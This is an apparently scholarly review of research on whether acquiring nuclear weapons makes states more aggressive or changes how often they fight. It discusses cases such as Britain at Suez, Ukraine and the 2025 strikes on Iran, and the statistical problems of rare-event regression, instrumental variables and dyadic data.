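| Aggression | Pursuing existing goals more belligerently | More, with old rivals |
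| Expansion | Adopting wider goals, including new alliances and rivalries | More, with new opponents |
| Independence | Acting in ways that an ally opposes or doesn't support | More if the ally had been holding the state back |
| Bolstering | Strengthening an existing ally or alliance | Fewer if it deters attacks on the ally |
| Steadfastness | Backing down less and defending the status quo more readily | Unclear: more resistance, but perhaps fewer challenges |
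| Compromise | Accepting less in an existing dispute | Fewer |

How a state uses its nuclear weapons depends on its situation when it acquires them. If it faces a serious threat to its territory or is already at war, Bell expects aggression and steadfastness towards the source of the threat. A safer state with a powerful protector would use its weapons to become more independent of that protector. Safe states would also stand firmer and bolster their weaker allies, and they would expand if their power is rising. Bell doesn't expect any of these states to compromise, and isn't sure that any state has ever used nuclear weapons to do so.

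Britain was safe, declining and protected by the United States, so his theory predicts independence, bolstering and steadfastness, but no increase in aggression or expansion. The dispute data fit the prediction of no increase. Britain averaged 2.6 militarized disputes a year in the ten years before 1955, when it could first deliver a nuclear weapon, and 2.3 in the ten years after. Counting only disputes in which Britain wanted to change the status quo makes no substantial difference.

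Britain's behaviour in the Middle East changed much more than these averages suggest. In 1951, Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, whose refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world and Britain's biggest overseas investment. By September, British forces were ready to attack Abadan within twelve hours of an order, but the cabinet decided against it because Washington was opposed. In 1954, after again failing to get American support, Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal Zone without the guaranteed right of return in wartime that it had wanted.

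The clearest comparison is over Buraimi, an oasis in south-eastern Arabia that Saudi forces occupied in 1952. Britain had the means to remove them but accepted arbitration at American urging. In October 1955, it abandoned the arbitration and drove the Saudis out without telling the United States beforehand. A year later it attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal despite explicit American opposition. (American financial pressure then helped force it to withdraw, so this independence had limits.)

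The best evidence that the bomb caused the change is that British leaders had said for years that they wanted it partly to depend less on the United States. They also used it to save money, keeping Britain's alliance commitments while cutting its armed forces from more than 800,000 in 1954 to 520,000 in 1960. Smaller forces could lower a country's dispute count even as its government became more willing to act alone.

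Still, the evidence that the bomb influenced Britain's actions over Buraimi and Suez is mostly timing, and Bell acknowledges that much of his evidence is correlational. Anthony Eden became prime minister in April 1955, just as Britain was acquiring usable nuclear weapons. Six months later he told the cabinet that Britain shouldn't let American reluctance restrict it too much. He cited Britain's dependence on Middle Eastern oil and its experience in the region, neither of which has anything to do with nuclear weapons. Eden had been foreign secretary during the earlier retreats, so the arrival of a leader with different views can't fully explain the change in policy, but he had more power as prime minister.

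The choice of 1955 as the start of Britain's nuclear years also matters. If one counts from Britain's first bomb test, in October 1952, the 1954 withdrawal from Suez and most of the restraint over Buraimi fall in the nuclear years, and the contrast is much weaker. Bell uses 1955 because Britain began to replace conventional forces with nuclear ones only when it could deliver the weapons.

### Whether the effect wears off

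Nuclear weapons may increase disputes only while they are new. Michael Horowitz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009) tests whether the length of time a state has had the bomb affects its disputes. He found that new nuclear states are significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges, meaning that they answer a militarized move with one of their own. Their opponents are also more likely to reciprocate their challenges. Both effects reverse over time.

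This finding concerns how states respond once a dispute has begun, not how often disputes occur. Suppose other states start ten disputes with a country in the decade before it gets the bomb and five in the decade after. If the country reciprocates in four of the ten and three of the five, its reciprocation rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent even though the number of disputes has halved.

Horowitz finds that rivals reciprocate a new nuclear state's challenges more often at first, perhaps because they don't want to let it set a precedent. This counts against a simple shield argument, which predicts that a new arsenal would frighten rivals into reciprocating less often from the start. The argument better fits states that have had nuclear weapons for longer, whose challenges more often go unanswered. But these states also answer fewer challenges themselves, so they don't seem to become more combative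 in general.

Michael Cohen, who wrote the study of Mao and Khrushchev described above, attributes the change to the fear that leaders learn in a dangerous crisis. He calls his position "optimistic pessimism" because he thinks pessimists exaggerate most dangers of proliferation other than this early aggression. He argues, for example, that the few preventive strikes on nuclear facilities would have happened even without the target's nuclear programme, and that they didn't escalate.

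Horowitz measures experience in years, but Cohen's theory depends on what happened in those years. It predicts that a state that has had the bomb for twenty years without a frightening crisis should still be dangerous, while one that came close to nuclear war in its third year should already be cautious. There are few cases to test this on. A severe crisis is also unusually bad by definition, so the years after it will tend to look calmer whether or not anyone has learned from it. The rival has been through the same crisis too, and if it becomes more careful, the new nuclear state may have fewer disputes without any change in its own leaders.

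### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Neither version of the wearing-off argument would predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because by then Moscow had possessed nuclear weapons for more than seventy years and had been through several serious crises. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government's official statement of nuclear policy, explains the invasion with the shield argument. According to Suh, it says Russian leaders used their arsenal as a "shield" behind which to attack Ukraine.

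The claim is most plausible as an explanation of why other countries didn't join the fighting. Ukraine fought back from the first day, so Russia's nuclear arsenal didn't frighten it into submission. NATO governments sent weapons but refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, citing the danger of war with Russia as a reason. If Russian leaders expected this, the invasion would have looked less risky to them. It's harder to say what NATO would have done if Russia had no nuclear weapons, since Ukraine wasn't a member and the alliance had no obligation to defend it.

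Suh replies that leaders like Vladimir Putin, who hold power personally and face few checks, are often more willing to take risks, so personalist rule could also explain the invasion. Both explanations could be true, since Putin's position may have made him willing to gamble and the arsenal may have led him to expect that NATO wouldn't fight. But Russia had nuclear weapons throughout the decades when it left Ukraine alone, so the weapons can't by themselves explain why it invaded in 2022. Suh makes a similar point about North Korea, whose provocations around American elections may continue a habit that predates its bomb.

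In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park argues more broadly, about the conflicts of 2025, that nuclear deterrence puts a "strategic ceiling" on violence and that governments can fight intensely below it without fearing total war. Park extends the stability-instability paradox to wars involving non-nuclear states whose nuclear-armed allies deter each other. This could help explain how such wars stay limited. It is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons make them more common, because looking only at conflicts that broke out omits the attacks that governments considered and then abandoned.

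## The case that the bomb changes little

Nuclear weapons could matter a great deal without changing how often states fight. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, argue that a new nuclear state gains influence, and that its rivals may settle with it on terms it prefers rather than fight. The political scientist John Mueller also expects little change, at least in major wars, but because he thinks the great powers had already stopped wanting such wars, which left few for the bomb to prevent.

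### Rivals change the terms

Gartzke and Jo build on the theory that war is a failure of bargaining. Fighting is expensive, so two governments should do better by agreeing in advance on the outcome a war would probably produce. An essay published by IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, explains that on this view war requires both a conflict of interest and something that keeps the two sides from making a deal.

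Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide territory worth 100, and the weaker one holds 40. In a war it would win 40 on average, but each side would lose 10 from the fighting. It would therefore accept any share above 30 rather than fight, and its rival would let it have anything up to 50. Both states prefer the current division to war.

The weaker state then builds a bomb, which raises its expected share from a war to 60. After subtracting the war's cost of 10, it will accept nothing below 50, and its rival will concede up to 70. Its old share of 40 is no longer enough, so it has a reason to threaten war. But the rival has a reason to give way, because conceding 15 would leave it with 45, while a war would leave it with 30 after costs. If the rival concedes in time, the border moves and the rate of fighting stays the same.

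In this theory, governments still fight because they misjudge each other. In an earlier article, *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argued that war typically results from things that neither researchers nor the governments involved can observe beforehand, such as a rival's willingness to suffer. Governments can take a bomb that everyone knows about into account when they bargain. But they will still misjudge other things, and it isn't obvious that the bomb makes those mistakes more or less common.

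This is the weakest step in the argument. Waltz would reply that governments make fewer fatal mistakes when the possible loss is so large, but an arsenal that its owner won't acknowledge, like Israel's, is one more thing for them to misjudge. The adjustment can also cause disputes, because if the new nuclear state gets its 15 by threatening an invasion, the threat itself counts as one. The number of disputes stays flat only if most rivals see the change coming and settle quietly, or if the bomb discourages about as many disputes as it causes.

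### Comparing states by an instrument

Gartzke and Jo also think that simple comparisons make nuclear weapons look more dangerous than they are, because states in danger are the ones that seek them. Suppose there are 200 states and the bomb has no effect on disputes. Forty states have hostile neighbours and average 2 disputes a year, while the other 160 average 0.25. If twelve of the forty build the bomb, those twelve average 2 disputes a year and the remaining 188 states average about 0.5, so the bomb seems to quadruple the rate.

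An analyst could control for hostile neighbours, but hostility is hard to measure. Gartzke and Jo instead used an instrument, meaning something that makes a state more likely to acquire the bomb but has no other connection with how often it fights. In the imaginary world, suppose that half the states have uranium, and that hostile neighbours are equally common in both halves. Ten of the states with uranium build the bomb, and two of those without it. The estimate then takes three steps:

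1. Compare how many states are nuclear in each half. The shares are 10 per cent and 2 per cent, a difference of 0.08.
2. Compare the average number of disputes in each half, counting nuclear and non-nuclear states together. Both halves average 0.6, so the difference is zero.
3. Divide the difference in disputes by the difference in nuclear status. Zero divided by 0.08 is zero, which is the right answer.

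The method works only if uranium makes the bomb more likely and affects disputes in no other way. Small violations of the second condition greatly distort the estimate, because the last step divides by a small number. Large countries, for instance, are more likely to contain uranium and also tend to have more neighbours. If that raised the average in the uranium half from 0.60 to 0.64, the method would estimate that the bomb adds 0.04 divided by 0.08, or half a dispute a year, which is about the size of the reduction estimated by Fearon's regression.

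Good instrumental variables for nuclear weapons are hard to find. In their earlier work on why states proliferate, Jo and Gartzke treated proliferation as requiring both willingness and opportunity. Measures of willingness, such as military threats, make poor instruments because threats cause disputes directly. Measures of opportunity are more promising. Jo and Gartzke compiled an index for 192 countries that gives one point for each of seven resources: uranium, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, specialists in electronics and explosives, nitric acid production, and electricity production.

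Most of these resources also help a country fight conventional wars. In the index, a country has metallurgical capability if it produces steel or aluminium, but these also go into tanks and aircraft, and nitric acid goes into conventional explosives. An instrument that relied on these resources would partly measure conventional strength. Uranium deposits are mostly geological luck, so they come closer to meeting the second condition. But they do badly on the first, since Canada, Australia and Niger have plenty of uranium and no nuclear weapons.

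Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, gives a broader reason to doubt the first condition. He took 31 variables that earlier studies had considered significant causes of proliferation and tested them in several ways. For example, he checked whether each variable's apparent effect survived when he changed which others were in the regression, and he fitted a model to part of the data to see how well it predicted the rest. Only a minority of the 31 strongly explained which states had proliferated, and even fewer improved the predictions.

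Weak instruments also make estimates imprecise. With the invented figures above, the instrumented estimate's margin of error would be roughly six times that of the simple comparison, so a margin of 0.2 disputes a year would grow to about 1.2. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with half a dispute fewer each year, as Fearon found, or half a dispute more.

### More status, about as much fighting

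Using their instrument, Gartzke and Jo found that nuclear weapons raise a state's diplomatic status "without much affecting whether states fight". The bargaining argument predicts this result, which also fits Beardsley and Asal's finding that nuclear states more often win crises against non-nuclear opponents. However, instrumental-variable estimates can be imprecise, so finding little effect on fighting does not show that the effect is zero.

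Fox and colleagues reproduced the status result in 2020 using the original data and code, according to FORRT's *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, an entry in a database of replications. They got the same coefficient as Gartzke and Jo for the effect of nuclear weapons on recognition by other countries, 0.168 with a standard error of 0.033. The estimate is about five standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reproduction covers only this result, not the finding about disputes, and rerunning the same code can't show whether the instrument was valid.

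The status finding has another possible explanation. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, a review of the new statistical research in the same journal issue, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) complained that this research overlooked prestige as a motive. A government that wants recognition may build a bomb and also open embassies, host summits and lobby for seats on international bodies. Its status could then rise for reasons unrelated to the bomb. An instrumental variable solves this problem only if it is unrelated to the government's ambitions.

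Montgomery and Sagan also wanted more research on statistical outliers, and used the 1999 Kargil war to show the danger of relying on standard datasets. In a dataset with thousands of quiet years, a finding of no average effect can obscure a single war between nuclear powers, and a government might give that war more weight than the average.

Gartzke has since become more cautious about what statistics can settle. In *Social Scientific Analysis of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), he and Matthew Kroenig, who expected a nuclear Iran to become much more aggressive, acknowledge that recent studies point to major limits on causal inference about proliferation, and that scholars may know much less than they had believed. They still see plenty of room for useful research.

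### Mueller's doubts about the long peace

In his 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would have avoided another world war even without the bomb. Both had just fought one and knew how destructive it was, and both had come out of it as the leading powers, with little to gain from another. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West, and American industry, which had outproduced every other country's during the war, was a deterrent in itself. Mueller accepted that a nuclear war would be worse than a conventional world war, but he compared the difference to that between jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and jumping from a fifth-floor one, since hardly anyone would choose either.

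The deterrence condition illustrates his point. If a government could gain 100 from a war, but sees a 20 per cent chance that it will turn into a world war with a loss of 5,000, the expected loss is 1,000. The government already has ample reason to stay at peace. Nuclear weapons might raise the possible loss to 50,000, but that would only strengthen the reason it already has.

The best reply came from Robert Jervis, who argued that nuclear weapons change more than the size of the loss. A government can always hope to win a conventional war quickly, before its losses mount. Germany knew how much it had lost in the First World War and still attacked France in 1940, defeating it in six weeks. A government with a similar plan might put the chance of a long, ruinous war at 1 per cent. If such a war would mean a loss of 5,000, the expected loss is only 50, and the war looks worth fighting. If a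 nuclear war would mean a loss of 50,000, the same 1 per cent gives an expected loss of 500. As Waltz pointed out, winning the battles doesn't protect the cities, so even a clever plan of attack can't remove this risk.

Mueller treats Hitler as an exception, a leader who wanted war when almost nobody else in Europe did. That is a reasonable view of 1939, but by taking it Mueller concedes a lot to Jervis. If peace without nuclear weapons depends on nobody like Hitler taking power in a major country, the bomb may still be useful protection against such a leader. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to see who is right.

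Mueller's argument is also narrower than Gartzke and Jo's. It concerns major war among great powers and implies little about border clashes or smaller states with disputed territory. He doesn't deny that nuclear weapons affected rhetoric and military budgets. But if the status finding is sound, the weapons also changed how other governments treated the states that had them, which is harder to reconcile with "essential irrelevance".

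### Danger on the way to the bomb

Rivals can adjust the terms once a state has the bomb, but a deal is harder to reach while the state is still building one, because its rival has no reason to believe a promise to demand nothing more when the state is stronger. Suppose the rival expects to lose influence worth 15 a year if the state gets the bomb. A strike would bring the rival losses of 100 and has an even chance of stopping the programme for twenty years. It would save the rival 150 on average (half of 20 × 15), which is more than the 100 it would lose. If success would stop the programme for only two years, the strike would save 15 on average, and the rival would be better off not striking.

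Sobek, Foster and Robison tested this logic in *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012), which found that the risk of attack rises as a state nears the bomb. They argue that a weapons programme signals an intent to change the bargaining environment fundamentally. Because the change comes slowly, rivals have time and reason to settle old grievances by force before the programme is complete. The increase in risk was especially clear in disputes over territory, perhaps because a rival that holds disputed land expects the new nuclear state to demand it.

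This rise in risk, and the drop once the state has the bomb, can distort a before-and-after comparison as badly as hostile neighbours distort a comparison between states. In the next example, the bomb again has no lasting effect on how often a state is attacked.

| State and period | Attacks on it per year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Typical state that never seeks the bomb | 0.4 |
| State with hostile neighbours, before it is close to a bomb | 1.0 |
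| The same state in the last five years before the bomb | 2.5 |
| The same state with the bomb | 1.0 |

Comparing the state's nuclear years with the period before it was close to a bomb correctly shows that the bomb has no effect on the number of attacks, provided that nothing else has changed. Two other comparisons can mislead. The nuclear state suffers 0.6 more attacks a year than the typical state because its neighbours are hostile, but an analyst may conclude that the bomb provokes attacks. The ten years before the state got the bomb average 1.75 attacks a year because half of them were unusually dangerous. An analyst who compares them with the first ten nuclear years finds 0.75 fewer attacks a year and may conclude that the bomb deters attacks.

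Fearon's nine-state comparison may make the second mistake. It also leaves out states that sought the bomb and never got it. Jo and Gartzke list twelve such states up to 2002, including North Korea, which has since acquired the bomb, and Iraq, whose programme they date from 1973 to 2002. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the American-led coalition attacked Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. A comparison limited to states that succeeded therefore misses some of the worst dangers of seeking the bomb.

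A government already close to a bomb would still benefit from the fall from 2.5 to 1.0, and that might be a good reason to finish. A government deciding whether to start also has to count the dangerous years, which bring 7.5 additional attacks in the example. Even if the bomb then reduced attacks by 0.3 a year, it would take 25 years to offset them.

The dangerous years before a state has a bomb also complicate instrumental-variable estimates. Industrial capability makes a state more likely to start a weapons programme, and the programme may attract attacks whether or not it ever produces a bomb. Capability would then affect disputes through the programme as well as through possession of the bomb, and an analyst who used it as an instrument could wrongly attribute those attacks to possession.

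Sobek and his co-authors may have cause and effect reversed, because a government that expects war may speed up its weapons programme. Their finding also depends on knowing when each programme began, which is often a matter of judgement. In their codebook, Jo and Gartzke list Yugoslavia's first programme as starting in 1948, but then say they date it from 1953. A rival list by Ariel Levite, which they cite, adds Egypt, Italy and Switzerland, among others. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which discusses the Non-Proliferation Treaty, warns that with so few cases and so much secrecy, small coding changes can reverse a finding.

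### The strikes on Iran

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 closely fits the pattern that Sobek and his co-authors describe. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons. On 13 June, Israel began bombing nuclear sites and missile bases and killing commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran had no bomb, and American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that it wasn't building one. Israel was responding to Iran's ability to build one quickly.

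Jo and Gartzke date the current Iranian programme from 1984, when the country opened a nuclear research centre at Isfahan. Iraq bombed the unfinished reactor at Bushehr during its war with Iran in the 1980s, but Israel and the United States went four decades without openly bombing Iranian nuclear sites. This suggests closeness to a weapon matters more than having a programme. Sabotage long before the open attacks weakens that inference somewhat. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and dispute data exclude such covert acts.

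Israel also had other reasons to attack. It had exchanged direct strikes with Iran twice in 2024, damaging Iranian air defences, and had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border. So the two countries might well have fought in 2025 even without Iran's nuclear programme, as Michael Cohen claims about earlier preventive strikes. But without the programme, it's much less likely that the United States would have bombed Fordow.

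A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. By the arithmetic above, such a short delay is worth a war only if the attacker fears an enormous loss or can strike again with little harm to itself. Israeli leaders have long called an Iranian bomb a threat to their country's existence, so their estimate of the loss was far above 15 a year.

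If Iran eventually built a bomb and the attacks then stopped, a comparison like Fearon's would include the 2025 strikes in the "before" years, and the bomb would appear to have caused the change.

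## Why the statistical studies disagree

Three articles in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* used much the same data on pairs of states but reached different conclusions. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that disputes and wars are both more likely when only one state in a pair has nuclear weapons. It also found that when both have them, war is much less likely but the two sides take more risks in lesser disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

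Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (not the Steven Miller who rechecked the dispute data) reanalysed his data and found no significant effect in pairs of nuclear states, either on war or on lesser conflict. They still found the extra low-level conflict in asymmetric pairs, where only one state has the bomb. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, then reanalysed their work and found that this effect wasn't robust either. In his results, nuclear states are no more likely than others to start disputes and are less often the targets of them.

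The three studies differ in how they analyse an event as rare as war and in which pairs of states they treat as a fair comparison, though they give nearly the same account of what happened.

### Zero wars and a factor of 2.7 million

Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, summarizes Rauchhaus's data on war in dyad-years, each of which is one pair of states observed for one year. Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons had 805 dyad-years without war and none with war. All other pairs had 454,752 without war and 62 with war, or roughly one war for every 7,300 dyad-years.

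Analysts usually study a yes-or-no outcome such as war with a logistic regression. In outline, it is:

*log odds of war* = *a* + *b* × *both nuclear* + *controls*

Here *both nuclear* is 1 if both states have nuclear weapons and 0 otherwise, and having two nuclear states multiplies the odds of war by *e* to the power *b*. The estimates of *a* and *b* are the values that make the observed data most probable. When one group has no wars, which statisticians call separation, no finite value of *b* is best. The table shows why, using Rauchhaus's counts and ignoring the controls.

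| War rate of nuclear pairs, compared with other pairs | Wars expected in 805 dyad-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 1.1 | 33% |
| The same | 0.11 | 90% |
| One tenth | 0.011 | 99% |
| One 2.7-millionth | 0.00000004 | Almost exactly 100% |

A lower rate always fits a little better, so the computer keeps making *b* more negative until the improvement is too small to register. The result therefore depends on the software's settings. Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, gives an example from American politics, where no Democratic governor in his data opposed a particular expansion of health insurance. From the same data, the software estimated a coefficient of about −20 at its default precision and −36 at its highest. The first estimate divides the odds of opposition by 485 million, and the second by four quadrillion.

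Bell and Miller calculated that Rauchhaus's results imply nuclear pairs are about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war (a coefficient of about −14.8). Applied to the average war rate in his data, that reduction means a nuclear pair would fight one war every 20 billion years. The 36 pairs formed by today's nine nuclear powers would together fight one about every 550 million years. In an account of their replication, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute the figure to a computational error. They could find the error because the journal requires authors to deposit their data and code, and because they could reproduce Rauchhaus's results before criticizing them.

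The error doesn't show that the bomb fails to prevent war. But the table has so few dyad-years for nuclear pairs that the absence of war in them proves little. If nuclear pairs fought wars at the average rate, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. Zero wars would be surprising by the usual one-in-twenty standard only if we expected about three, which would require a rate 27 times the average.

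More recent data help only slightly. Bailo and Goldsmith have 1,115 nuclear dyad-years for 1954 to 2010. If such pairs fought one war per 1,000 dyad-years, a rate several times that of other pairs in Rauchhaus's data, the chance of seeing no war in the whole period would still be about one in three. The data are even less informative than this calculation implies, because it treats each year as independent, and two states at peace this year will probably be at peace next year too.

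### Where Kargil goes

The count of zero wars between nuclear states also depends on whether the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers by then, is counted as a war. Rauchhaus's data contain no war between nuclear states, so they don't count Kargil as one. Bell and Miller's data probably contain none either, since Rainey cites their article as an example of how researchers respond to separation, the statistical problem that such a zero creates. Bailo and Goldsmith cite sources that put the fighting above the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, but on their own scale of conflict, which reaches 7 for some other pairs, India and Pakistan never score above 5.92 as nuclear powers. Suh studies the start of disputes at any level, so whether Kargil was a war doesn't affect his analysis.

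The other studies' results depend heavily on whether Kargil counts as a war. Counting it as one would give Rauchhaus's nuclear pairs one war in 805 dyad-years, about nine times the rate of other pairs. Nuclear pairs would then look unusually prone to war instead of almost immune to it, because of a single coding decision about a conflict that lasted less than three months.

### Repairing the estimate

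Bell and Miller replaced Rauchhaus's method with penalized estimation, which keeps the coefficient finite by adding a mild assumption about its likely size. Political scientists most often use the version developed by the statistician David Firth. With a single yes-or-no explanatory variable, it amounts to adding half an observation to each of the four cells of the two-by-two table.

Adding half an observation has a large effect on an empty cell but a negligible one on a cell of 454,752. In Beiser-McGrath's example using Rauchhaus's data, the war rate becomes 0.5 in 806 for nuclear pairs and 62.5 in 454,815 for other pairs. Nuclear pairs now appear about four and a half times more likely to fight, although they never fought in the data. (Beiser-McGrath gives six times, because he divides rounded rates.) Nuclear pairs would need about 3,640 dyad-years without war before this method gave them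 the lower war rate. Starting from Rauchhaus's 805, today's 36 pairs would take nearly another 80 years to accumulate that many.

That calculation leaves out control variables, so Bell and Miller's own estimate may not have the wrong sign. But controls don't always prevent the problem. Beiser-McGrath also studied economic sanctions, using about 370,000 dyad-years that included Bell and Miller's data on wars. No pair of countries had new sanctions and a war in the same year, yet Firth's method produced a statistically significant positive estimate of the effect of sanctions on the risk of war, with or without controls.

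Beiser-McGrath instead prefers to assume that moderate effects are more plausible than enormous ones, without favouring either direction. In the basic comparison above, this assumption can't turn an absence of wars into evidence of danger. But when the data contain so little information, the estimate comes mostly from the assumption. Rainey (2016) warned in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* that the default repair often produces smaller effects and narrower margins of error than even a highly sceptical analyst would assume. Bell and Miller's finding of no significant effect therefore needs some of the same caution as Rauchhaus's finding of an enormous one, because their method could hide a real but moderate effect.

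Rainey's later article shows how to test for an effect without such an assumption. The usual test divides a coefficient by its standard error, which measures its uncertainty. Under separation, the standard error grows faster than the coefficient, so the result is never significant. In Rainey's hypothetical example, a treatment perfectly predicts 500 successes and 500 failures, yet the test gives *p* = .998. A likelihood ratio test avoids this problem by measuring how much better the model fits the data when it allows for an effect. Applied to Rauchhaus's four numbers, without controls, it gives *p* of about .64. This supports Bell and Miller's reading that the absence of war between nuclear powers isn't statistically remarkable when one compares them with all other pairs.

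All other pairs of states may not be the right comparison for pairs of nuclear powers. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear powers have other reasons not to fight each other. Most are far apart, and a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive anyway. These reasons make peace between nuclear powers weaker evidence that the bomb prevents war. On the other hand, some nuclear powers have had unusually serious quarrels, which makes peace between them stronger evidence.

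### A few rivalries raise the average

Lesser disputes are common enough that empty cells aren't a problem, but an average can still mislead. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010, the average depends heavily on a few rivalries. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Dyad-years | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state nuclear | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
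| One state nuclear | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states nuclear | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| *Of these:* India–Pakistan | 1 | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States–China | 1 | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 1 | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States–Pakistan | 1 | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China | 1 | 47 | 0.80 |
| The other 39 nuclear pairs | 39 | 922 | About 0.04 |

Pairs of nuclear states average six times as much conflict as pairs with one nuclear state. But five of the 44 such pairs account for about 86 per cent of that conflict, and without them the two averages are about the same. Twenty-five of the 44 had no conflict. France and Britain, for example, had no disputes in 51 years as nuclear powers, but nuclear weapons are not a plausible explanation for that.

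Rauchhaus found more lesser disputes between nuclear states, but Bell and Miller found no increase once they accounted for how much each pair had fought before both sides had the bomb. The case of India and Pakistan helps explain why this adjustment matters. They had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, long before either had nuclear weapons, so a high level of conflict afterwards isn't by itself evidence that the weapons made things worse.

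Pooling thousands of pairs also makes estimates look more precise than they are. All 44 nuclear pairs involve the same ten states, and a crisis involving the United States can affect several of its relationships at once. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) measures the effect on standard errors, using data from the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal on 1,178 pairs between 1885 and 1991. Compared with treating every yearly observation of a pair as independent, accounting for both repeated years and shared members makes some standard errors about ten times as large. Studies usually account only for repeated years of the same pair, which still leaves the standard errors considerably too small.

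A tenfold increase in standard errors would make most findings statistically insignificant. An effect that appeared to be five standard errors from zero would be only half a standard error away, and could easily be chance. We can't assume the correction is this large for nuclear weapons, but a study that reports high significance from several hundred thousand dyad-years deserves some suspicion until its authors have checked how large it is.

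### Is the nuclear state bolder?

Bell and Miller's positive finding concerns asymmetric pairs, and it supports the wider-interests argument more than the shield argument. They found that nuclear states start conflicts with countries they hadn't fought before, but not that these states regularly attack stronger opponents that had previously deterred them. For Iran, they concluded that a bomb shouldn't lead to more conflict with Israel, the United States or old enemies such as Iraq and Saudi Arabia. They expected it to bring disputes with new adversaries in the Gulf or the wider Middle East instead.

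Suh argues that this evidence of emboldenment depends on two choices Bell and Miller made. They included every possible pair of states, and they used pooled regressions, which assume that pairs differ only in ways the control variables capture. Including every pair fills the comparison group with states that were very unlikely to have a dispute with each other. Bailo and Goldsmith similarly object that Rauchhaus's analysis gives Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan.

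The second choice can make a state look aggressive even if the bomb has no effect on its aggression. Suppose a state starts two disputes with its main rival in the ten years before it gets the bomb, and the rival starts three. In the next ten years the state again starts two, but the rival starts only one. A typical pair of non-nuclear states might have one dispute in a century, so the nuclear state looks very aggressive by comparison and also seems to attract attacks. But it is just as aggressive as it was before it got the bomb, and its rival now starts two-thirds fewer disputes.

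Bell and Miller's controls for earlier conflict would remove part of this distortion, but they would not account for unmeasured differences. When Suh dealt with differences between pairs in other ways, the deterrent effect was robust but the emboldening effect no longer was. In a summary for a general audience, Suh adds that the deterrent effect holds whether or not the opponent also has nuclear weapons. He writes there that nuclear states are less often "involved" in disputes, whereas in the article's abstract he describes them as less often targets. Both can be true, because a state that starts as many disputes as before but is targeted in fewer will be involved in fewer overall.

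Suh's criticism of pooling is convincing, and his finding on emboldenment is better supported than Bell and Miller's. But fixed effects, the most common method of removing differences between pairs, gains no information about the bomb's effect from pairs whose nuclear status never changes. A standard fixed-effects logistic regression also drops every pair that never had a dispute. The remaining sample can be small and unusual, so a real emboldening effect might be estimated too imprecisely to detect. Suh accepts that nuclear weapons may embolden some states.

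Suh's deterrent finding is also less convincing if it relies on comparing states with their own past, because some of the fall in attacks may only be a return to normal after the dangerous years before acquisition. His results are therefore stronger evidence against a general emboldening effect than for a general deterrent one.

### Seventy years on each side of 1945

Olmedo González (2023), in *Conflictos interestatales antes y después de las armas nucleares, 1875-2014*, uses a simpler method, difference-in-differences. He takes the change in conflict among pairs of states that had a nuclear member after 1945 and subtracts the change over the same period among pairs that never had one. This removes permanent differences between the two groups, as well as any trend they share.

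His sample contains the 29 states that existed before 1875 and remained independent until 2014, apart from interruptions of less than ten years. They form 406 pairs, which give 56,028 dyad-years. The rates below are dyad-years of conflict per 1,000 dyad-years.

| Conflict and group | 1875–1944 | 1945–2014 | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, pairs with a nuclear state | 15.7 | 5.3 | −10.3 | −66% |
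| War, other pairs | 6.0 | 0.7 | −5.3 | −89% |
| Lesser disputes, pairs with a nuclear state | 34.9 | 38.6 | +3.7 | +11% |
| Lesser disputes, other pairs | 10.1 | 7.1 | −3.0 | −30% |

The war rate fell by 5.0 more in the nuclear group than in the other group, while the rate of lesser disputes rose by 6.7 relative to it. Olmedo González concludes that nuclear weapons reduce war and increase smaller conflicts, and that the stability-instability paradox fits the results best.

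The conclusion that nuclear weapons prevent war depends on measuring the change in absolute terms. In percentage terms, war fell less in the nuclear group than in the comparison group, where it fell by 89 per cent. The same percentage fall in the nuclear group would have brought its rate after 1945 to 1.8 per 1,000, but the actual rate was three times that. The same figures can therefore be read as evidence that nuclear weapons prevent wars or that they cause them, because the data do not determine which trend the nuclear group would otherwise have followed. The finding that lesser disputes rose is more robust because it holds on either measure.

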